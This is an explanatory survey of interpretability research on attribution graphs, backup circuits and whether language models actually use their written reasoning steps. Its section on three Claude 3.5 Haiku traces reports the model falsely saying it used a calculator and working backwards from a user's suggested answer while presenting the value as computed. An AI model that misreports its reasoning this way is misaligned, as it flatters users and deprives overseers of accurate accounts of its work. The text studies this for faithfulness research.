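An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network's internal features contributed to one output token and to each other. Researchers use it to try to examine the undisturbed run. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applies to its own systems.

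### From a network to a graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a collection of artificial neurons that works on the vector at one position without drawing on the others. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so a diagram of neurons would be almost unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with *features*. These are units that stay at zero on most tokens and often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. If $x$ is the vector that enters a layer, the activations $a$ of that layer's features are

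$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}\,x)$$

where $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned numbers, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature reads the vector at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

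Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which supply the part of the MLPs' output that the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights, and the denominators the network uses to rescale (normalise) its vectors, at their values from the original run. On that one prompt, the corrected model has exactly the same activations and output scores as the original.

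Freezing these values also makes the calculation between one feature and the next linear, so it consists only of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, including those that run through attention. These contributions are the edges of the graph. The input to a feature, before the threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges:

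$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 647" has a threshold of 1 and receives these inputs at the answer position in the trace for 204 + 443:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for 644, from the trace | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature for 3, from the trace | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature for 204 + 443, from the question | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
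| Feature that favours round numbers | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error term | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inputs total 5.5, which is above the threshold, so the feature is active at that value. Without the contribution from 644, the total would be 2.5 and the feature would still be active. A removal test that measured only whether the feature was active would therefore show no effect. The graph lists 644's contribution as 3.0 whether or not the other inputs would have been enough to activate the feature.

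Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential ones. This typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. The algorithm doesn't distinguish positive from negative influence, so the remaining features include some that lowered the score of the chosen token. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting diagram on the original model, for instance by inhibiting a group and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted.

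Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59. One path computed the final digit while others estimated the size of the sum, and the paths combined in features for 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would have given 92, so the network's addition is less orderly than the graph. A written line such as "644 + 3 = 647" could be accurate about the numbers and operations even if the network adds through several overlapping estimates.

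### A graph for the disputed step

An accurate and complete graph for the first 647 in the trace would separate most of the structures that can lie behind a null removal result:

| Structure | Path from 644 to 647 | Path from the direct addition to 647 |
|---|---|---|
| Working trace | Yes | No |
| Idle trace | No | Yes |
| Two active routes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded reading | No | Yes |

Unlike switching whole routes on and off, the graph distinguishes a working trace, an idle trace and two active routes. It cannot distinguish the idle trace from the discarded reading, because they differ only in whether the written calculation would take over if the direct addition failed, and a graph of one run does not show that. But it still shows that 644 did not help produce the answer, which is true in both cases.

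The path has to start from the token "644" itself. The vector at that position may also hold information that attention brought from the question, and a later head can copy this along with the number. A path that only passes through the position of "644" might therefore begin at 204 and 443 in the question.

### Three traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to compare one faithful trace from Claude 3.5 Haiku with two unfaithful ones.

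In the faithful case, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph showed no calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing, but they cannot rule out a calculation that their method missed. For example, the model might have favoured some digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

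The third trace also required the cosine of 23423, which the model then had to multiply by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8. So the model worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its text presented that value as a calculated cosine.

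The researchers tested this explanation by inhibiting each group of features, which made features further along the path less active. Inhibiting the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for writing 8 made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and inhibiting those for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the trace consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although the trace sometimes included second-guessing along the way.

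The varied hints are good evidence that the cosine trace depended on the user's suggestion. The square root result is a null result, which does not by itself rule out an influence from the hint that was too weak to change the answer. The graph helps in the square root case because it shows a calculation that could account for the 8.

All three graphs show how the question or the user's hint led the model to write an intermediate value in the trace. They don't show whether that value affected the final answer. In the third case, the model may have reached its final 4 by multiplying the written 0.8 by 5, or it may have copied the 4 from the user. Varying the hint cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the answer would change either way. A researcher would need to compute another graph for the final 4 and look for a path that begins at 0.8.

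If there were such a path, the two graphs together would trace the answer back through the written cosine to the hint. Production is transitive on Hall's account, so both the hint and the step would have helped to produce the answer. The model would then have used the step as described, even though the text misrepresents where the step's value came from. For the running total "644", a graph for 644 could show that the model computed it as stated, but only a graph for 647 can show that the model then used it.

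Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as a proof of concept. The prompts are somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) accepts that circuit tracing can distinguish faithful computation from rationalisation, but objects that it is labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

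### How far a path is evidence of production

A path in an attribution graph is closer to evidence of production than an ordinary removal result, because it describes features that were active on that run. Ameisen and colleagues come close to Hall's distinction when they warn that necessity can be too strict a standard. They write that a mechanism may be worth identifying even if it was not strictly necessary for the output, especially when several mechanisms work in parallel.

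The edges still have a counterfactual meaning. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input would change per unit change in the source, with attention, normalisation and the error terms held fixed. An edge therefore records a small, local dependence, and a path resembles the chains of dependence that Lewis used to deal with early preemption. A path handles backups better than Lewis's chains do because it measures how much input a feature receives, not just whether the feature is on, and because the other sources stay at their actual values, so no backup can respond.

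The strength of the evidence from a path depends on how closely the substitute model matches the original. The two can have the same activations on a prompt but produce them by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a linear approximation of a curve, which matches the curve at one point and diverges from it further away. They also describe a probable mismatch on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, where they saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder don't show this exchange, because the transcoder merges a computation repeated over many layers into a single feature. Such a graph may identify the right source but omit the intermediate events that Hall's definition of production relies on.

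The measured agreement is reasonable over short distances. Across pairs of features, the influence that the graph assigned to the upstream feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating it had on the downstream one. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This evidence supports a single edge better than a long path from the trace to the answer.

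Interventions are the main check on a graph, but backups can hide their effects too. In most of these tests, Lindsey and colleagues keep attention frozen and hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so that part of the network cannot compensate. But then some of the effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction, so they give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Because a successful backup would hide the effect there, a predicted change in the output supports the graph much more strongly than a null result counts against it.

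The researchers also usually push features to negative values rather than setting them to zero. This makes an effect easier to see, but it is more like writing a wrong number in the trace than deleting the right one, because it may add something to the calculation that was not there before.

### Suppressed features and missing attention

By default, an attribution graph contains only active features, so it leaves out features that mattered because they were suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default, and features for well-known people and for questions with known answers inhibit them. If the model correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan, the answer may depend on that suppression, but the suppressed features will not appear in the graph. Researchers can add inactive features if they already suspect which ones matter,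 for example from comparing the prompt with one about an invented person.

For the ticket question, a graph for the answer 647 would have the same gap. It would show the addition but omit the inactive misreading, so it would miss the role of the clarifying sentence. The graph would correctly show what produced the answer in Hall's sense, but it would be seriously incomplete as an account of what the answer depended on.

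The treatment of attention is a greater problem because it can also hide producers. A graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this only to the earlier "Sally", without showing that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

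A graph for 647 could likewise show 644 entering the calculation without explaining why the attention heads selected 644 and not 604. Suppose the trace also contained the words "now add the units", which supplied no number but directed attention to the 3. Those words would have helped bring about the answer, yet they might have almost no connection to it in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graph for the suggested cosine answer does not explain why the model attended to the user's hint.

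Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a partial remedy. Before softmax, the score that a head gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If researchers write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \,(u_m^{\top} W_{QK} v_n) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

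Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of the features at positions $i$ and $j$, $u_m$ and $v_n$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. In the Aunt Sally example, features at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle contributed strongly to the scores. When the researchers removed these features from only the attention calculation, the model began to predict other names.

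This explains the score of one position, but softmax makes positions compete for attention, and the method does not automatically identify what kept attention away from the alternatives. It also uses a different kind of feature, and with these features the edges through the MLPs are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to change the model's answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. If so, backups complicate the tests of attention too.

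### Parallel routes and the reading of earlier steps

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku used several parallel paths to the output on almost every prompt they investigated. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". Features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the direct path was not strong enough to preserve the original answer.

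Parallel paths are therefore not always backups for each other. In 36 + 59, they supply different parts of the answer, and in the Dallas case one path may only strengthen a result that the other largely determines. The finding makes it likely that more than one path contributes when a model writes 647, but it does not establish that each path is sufficient by itself, as symmetric overdetermination requires.

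Earlier work had found evidence that parallel routes run through reasoning traces too. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on puzzles about invented creatures. A question might state that lempuses are tumpuses, that tumpuses are bright and that Max is a lempus, and ask whether Max is bright. After writing "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a", the model has to supply "tumpus", which appears in both the question and the trace.

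They identified the attention heads that wrote the correct word into the final vector and traced where those heads got it. Several heads, all in the second half of the network, wrote the same word at once. Some routes led back to the question, some to the trace and some to worked examples earlier in the prompt. The word came from the model's own trace in steps that drew an inference and from the question in steps that copied a statement.

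Dutta and colleagues looked for all these routes together without switching any of them off, because they expected backup circuits to interfere. Their result is useful evidence that a model reads earlier steps while it also reads the question, but weaker evidence about how much each route contributed. They had already knocked out the attention heads outside a selected subset, after which the model kept about 90 per cent of its original accuracy, and they did not analyse the MLPs. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, covers a wider set of studies and similarly finds that models combine step-by-step calculation with parallel shortcuts and occasionally rationalise after the fact.

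In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tracked how values are transformed through arithmetic traces. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the trace worked out B before A. They trained linear probes to read the two values from the activations at each token and layer. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe found the value of A in 17.9 per cent of cases before the trace began and in nearly all cases during it. For B, which takes one addition, accuracy was 50.5 per cent before the trace and reached 100 per cent during it.

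They then patched activations from a run on a different problem into the original run, without changing the trace's text. Patching activations in the trace often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching those in the question had little effect. The influence was also local. To change a token, they had to patch the equation containing it, the latest equation with the information needed to calculate it, or the latest one that stated a relevant value. So the model seemed to pass each result to the next equation, as the text describes.

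This works like a mark test, and it is stronger evidence of transformation than deletion would be, because a specific foreign value entered the trace and a matching answer came out. The weak effect of patching the question is harder to interpret. In the original run, the model might also have calculated the same answer directly from the question, but this calculation might have been too weak to determine the answer once the two routes disagreed. A null result from removing a step is ambiguous in the same way.

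Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the model's computation, at least in their controlled setting. They chose problems that should require intermediate steps, and they acknowledge that results may differ when a task is easy enough to solve without a trace. The sum 204 + 443 may be that easy, so their finding makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the model uses its trace there.

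In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein transferred features from prompts with worked examples to prompts without them. This raised the probability of the correct answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They took the features from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore shows that worked examples change the larger model's internal state in a useful way, but not that the model read a step it had written.

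### Using graphs to check reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to judge steps automatically from their graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They summarised each graph's structure in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the step was correct. On synthetic arithmetic, it ranked a random wrong step as more suspect than a random correct one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative method. A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance (57 per cent) on school mathematics problems in ordinary language.

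The classifier predicts correctness, not faithfulness. A model can write a false step and use it as stated, or write a true step and ignore it. One of the paper's examples does give evidence about how a model uses a step. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105. The researchers traced the mistake to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

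This intervention shows that the faulty step depended on the feature. The original error is better evidence of whether the model read its own trace. A correct direct calculation would have given 147, so the answer 105 suggests that the model used the written 98. Because the model made this error itself, there is no worry that the network might process an edited number as an anomaly. The evidence is still not conclusive, because a direct calculation with the same misreading of the brackets would also give 105.

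*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model trained to write long traces. It examines why the model writes "Wait" before it reconsiders a line of reasoning, and finds that the largest contributions come from features that promote such words. The graphs include only what changed when developers turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They help explain how the model came to write the word, but not whether the reconsideration affected the answer.

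*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses faithfulness more directly. Its method builds a small graph for each sentence of a trace, compares the sequence of graphs with a representation of the sentences themselves, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. It outperformed earlier detectors on four sets of labelled traces. However, the representation of the sentences also comes from the model's activations, so the method compares two internal summaries and does not check what a sentence asserts against what the network did.

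To save computation, Shen and colleagues trace only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen partly by a "counterfactual necessity score". They replace a token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. A method meant to reveal the actual computation therefore uses a test of dependence to help choose which tokens to trace. If the model used a token but would have recovered easily from its replacement, the token gets a low score and may be left out of the graph.

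## Experiments that separate use from necessity

An attribution graph describes an undisturbed run of the network. Most other experiments disturb the network, so their results depend on how the rest of it responds. Researchers first studied this response by removing attention heads, and later used similar methods on reasoning traces. The most informative experiments measure or block the response instead of recording only whether the answer changes.

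### Self-repair inside networks

The first well-documented case comes from GPT-2 small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes three "name mover" heads that write this name into the final vector. Knocking out all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Some heads that had contributed little became the main contributors, and the researchers called eight heads backup name movers. Heads that normally lower the right name's score also lowered it less, and one began to raise it.

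McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, and named it after the monster that grows new heads. They had the model complete facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the chosen token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also spoil the work of layers that build on it.

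Two responses explain the difference. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A removal test on such a layer would therefore show only about 30% of its contribution.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model that also shows why a null result is ambiguous. Let $u$ be the input, let a component $x$ normally pass it on unchanged, so that $x = u$, and let the output be

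$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, a later component erases whatever $x$ writes, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, a backup repairs any damage, and $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ never contributes to the output in the first case and normally supplies all of it in the second.

Some researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so trains the rest to work without them. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that even without dropout, training sometimes damages parts of a network, which would have the same effect.

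Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads, ordinary text and several model families. They measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head sometimes raised the score.

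Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation. Before computing the scores, the network divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the vector shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. This restores part of the score without any component taking over the head's work, so even real compensation does not prove that the network has a second route to the answer.

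### Backups and counterweights

Later measurements of the three name mover heads differ on the size of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the heads lowered the preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. *MURANO* (2026) reports a slight rise, from 3.484 to 3.520, when the experimenters replaced the heads' outputs with averages. But when they replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, these three heads had the largest negative effects. The same heads can therefore seem important or dispensable, depending on what replaces their output.

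Gong and colleagues also ran a held-fixed test, which removes a component while preventing its backup from responding. Removing the name movers alone lowered the preference for the right name by 0.28 and roughly tripled the direct contribution of the eight backups, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their outputs from the undisturbed run, the preference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85.

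Such a test requires knowing where the backups are. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers examine components one at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove the main components, $S$, and rank every other component $u$ by how much more it now matters:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

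This comparison ranked a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. For the sum 204 + 443, the same comparison could show that direct addition is available as a backup, but not whether it produced 647 on the first run.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then turned this signal down in stages. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they favour neither verdict, and at −1 they have the values that belong to the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal falls below some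 level. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution instead followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of these, 52 had a negative slope $\gamma$, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Suppose a counterweight has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. In the normal run it contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. Removing the signal, which sets it to 0, raises the contribution by 3 to 1, although the same rule determines the contribution in both runs.

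The lines also predicted the effects of doses that the researchers had not used in fitting, and the same law held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary and John task. The evidence for this kind of signal is good, but it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in the open model Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

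Counterweights complicate any test that measures scores. If the written calculation adds 5 to the score of 647 and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response, deleting 644 lowers the score by only 2. A researcher might wrongly infer that a second route supplied the missing 3.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Numbers were among the tokens with the most corrections. Finding 644 in the vector after one layer is weak evidence that later layers used it, because the next layer may have partly removed it.

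### Edited sums and frozen attention

Kang and colleagues at Brown University looked for a similar response to wrong numbers in a reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B followed 39.3% of their edits on average, but that figure does not show what it did with the others, so they also let it continue writing. A language model labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them by hand.

| What the model did after the edit | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
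|---|---|---|
| Correction: acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carried the error to a wrong final sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added an unnecessary step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues read recovery and override as signs that the model already had the answer and was justifying it. This reading is convincing for override but less so for recovery. In one example, the problem was 252 + 175, and the edited trace began with 252 + 500. The model continued with "− 325" and reached 427. It could have arrived at 325 by working back from a sum it already had, or by subtracting 175 from 500, which doesn't require the sum.

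The labels also show a flaw in tests that count unchanged final answers. A model that corrects an error and a model that follows it have both probably read the edited step, but only the second gives a different final answer. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to the measure Lanham and colleagues used.

Repeated numbers provided another backup. The trace states the finished sum twice in words before the model answers the user. When the researchers changed only the second statement, the model always gave the original sum. When they changed both, it gave the altered sum in 99.2% of cases.

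The frozen-attention experiment tested whether an edit to the trace changes where the attention heads attend. It imposed attention weights taken from 20 other sums, because using each sum's own undisturbed weights would not have separated the effect of the attention pattern from the damage done by imposing one. At the step of the form 604 + 40 = 644, weights from intact traces raised the share of edits the model followed from 21.1% to 73.3%, while weights from edited traces gave 14.7%.

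The simplest explanation is that the heads normally use the written total and attend to other sources when it appears wrong. If direct addition normally supplied the next total, heads attending to their usual positions should mostly have kept the original number. The result therefore favours a working trace or two active routes over an idle trace or a discarded reading.

Another possibility is that the imposed weights damaged the direct addition, leaving the edited number as the only source. The 14.7% result does not rule this out, because weights from intact and edited traces could damage different routes. Kang and colleagues found signs of damage at other steps. In the first sum of the trace, weights from edited runs often made the model write stray numbers. When the model only had to copy the finished sum, both kinds of imposed weights made it follow edits less often than it did when attention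 was free.

The layer window also needs careful interpretation. As described earlier, Kang and colleagues found that the model tended to follow an edit when they patched it in at a single layer from 5 to 19, using activations from a run on a different sum, in which the altered number was correct. They saw almost the same pattern when they patched every layer up to a chosen one, which puts the altered number into the early layers too. If later positions detected errors using information from those early layers, they should have detected the edit however far up the patching went, and the model should rarely have followed it. The researchers instead infer that the edited token's own vector acquires some mark of the error around layer 4 or 5, and that patching after this point removes the mark.

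The lower edge of the window could be explained without error detection. In the early layers, the vector at the second 604 may still be gathering information from the unedited first 604, which would bring back the original number. Patching a later layer would overwrite that information. The upper edge is simpler to explain, since by layer 19 the position that writes the next total has probably already read the information it uses.

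The frozen-attention effect was also less pronounced at most other steps. In a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, edits carried through significantly more often, and at any given step they did so either nearly always or almost never. The percentages for GPT-OSS-20B should therefore not be treated as typical of written reasoning.

### Latent thoughts

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it. A latent reasoning model feeds its last internal vector, called a "latent thought", back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small to use six latent thoughts, then tested what happened without the thoughts and what effect they could have in another run.

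The experiments used two existing designs. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts during training, while CODI compresses written reasoning into latent thoughts. One control was a Coconut variant that sometimes trained on examples from the wrong stage. Another replaced the latent thoughts with learned placeholder tokens that carried no information from the previous step. The table gives accuracy with the latent thoughts and after removing them.

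| Model | Graph problems, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

For the patching test, they ran the model on a partner problem with a different answer and copied in activations from the original run. They measured how far this restored the original output:

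$$\text{restoration} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from original output after patching}}{\text{distance from original output before patching}}$$

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value of 1 means full restoration and 0 means none.

On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts at once strongly restored the original output in CODI and in both versions of Coconut, including the mixed-stage version, which was more accurate without its thoughts. The thoughts could evidently steer the output even though the prompt favoured a different answer. This is stronger evidence of their influence than if the rest of the run had been blank.

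The rise from 30.8% to 39.1% also shows that some answers depended on the thoughts. Accuracy can rise by 8.3 percentage points only if at least 8.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and on those problems the model's wrong answer depended on the thoughts. Average accuracy alone can hide such changes, because it stays the same when equal numbers of answers improve and worsen.

On graph problems, which require following links between nodes, patching the thoughts restored nothing in any model. Yet researchers had found that successive thoughts seemed to represent several nodes at once and then give more weight to those that led to the target, as in a breadth-first search. Aswal and colleagues found this pattern in Coconut, but also in the placeholder model, which lacked the feedback that supposedly produced it. Removing the thoughts from either model left accuracy almost unchanged,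 so researchers could find what looked like reasoning in states that had little measurable effect on the output.

On arithmetic, readable intermediate results also did not track performance. The researchers could often decode correct intermediate numbers from the placeholder model's states, and more often than from CODI's, although CODI gave far more correct answers.

On the graph problems, the thoughts showed one sign of influence. When the researchers greatly amplified them in the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive, answers changed more often than after equal changes in random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of thoughts is a matter of degree. But amplifying a signal shows only what it could do at that strength. Their models were also small and trained separately on each task, so the contrast between arithmetic and graphs may partly reflect training.

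### Steps that researchers call decorative

Studies of written traces in larger models mostly rely on removal, and they deal with redundancy in different ways. Of those already discussed, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* does not block backup routes. Nikankin and colleagues mostly rule out the possibility that the model answers directly from the question, but they do not rule out redundancy between steps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue instead that redundancy cannot plausibly explain their results.

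They tested 16 models by removing one sentence of the trace at a time and asking for the answer again. The necessity rate is the share of removals that change the answer. It was 0.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, and 1.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on medical questions. When few individual steps are necessary, they call the reasoning scaffolding if the trace as a whole improves accuracy, and decorative if it does little for accuracy.

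Their argument against redundancy starts from $k$ independent pathways, each sufficient for the answer. Removing one step, they reason, can disrupt at most $1/k$ of the pathways, so the necessity rate $N$ should be at most $1/k$. This gives

$$N \leq \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \leq \frac{1}{N}$$

For GPT-5.4, $1/N$ is 1,000. They conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 pathways for a simple choice between positive and negative, which would be absurd.

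However, the inequality only sets an upper limit of 1,000 pathways, which is compatible with two. The premise is also mistaken, because the share of pathways that a removal disrupts is not the same as the share of removals that change the answer. If two independent pathways each suffice for the answer, removing a step breaks at most one, and the other still gives the answer. The necessity rate is therefore 0, not ½, and it remains 0 for any larger number of pathways.

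A rate near $1/k$ could arise if the model used one of $k$ pathways at random and could not switch to another. Removing a random step would then disrupt the pathway in use about one time in $k$. In that case the other pathways would not be backups, because they could not take over.

Real backups sometimes fail, which a better formula can include. Let $q$ be the share of steps that the model uses to reach its answer, and $r$ the share of those whose removal a backup successfully covers. If removing an unused step never changes the answer, then

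$$N = q(1 - r)$$

A rate of 0.1% could mean that the model uses every step and a backup covers 99.9% of removals ($q = 1$, $r = 0.999$). It could also mean that the model uses one step in a thousand and has no backup ($q = 0.001$, $r = 0$). We can't tell which is true from the removal rate alone. One obvious backup is rereading the review, such as "very, very slow", because the experimenters leave it in the prompt.

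Another of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments suggests that models they call decorative do sometimes use their steps. The researchers wrote reviews with either a single clue or conflicting ones, such as bad acting and a beautiful story. With conflicting clues, the necessity rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, and from 18% to 30% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. These models may use their steps only when the review is ambiguous, or they may always use them, with a clear review making up for a missing step. In either case, a low rate on clear reviews does not show that a model does not use its steps in general.

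They also compared how much attention small models paid to a real trace and to one with its sentences in random order. Qwen3-8B's attention differed between the two on most tasks, which suggests that it processed the content even where they considered the reasoning decorative. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed no difference on mathematics, yet removing steps changed its answers there 55% of the time. Attention is weak evidence of use, and in these results it did not indicate whether the steps were necessary.

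### Scores that combine necessity and sufficiency

Basu and Chakraborty add a second test, in which the model sees the question and only one step of its trace. The sufficiency rate is the share of steps with which it still gives the original answer. They combine the two rates as

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

where SLRC stands for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity. If two of six steps are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

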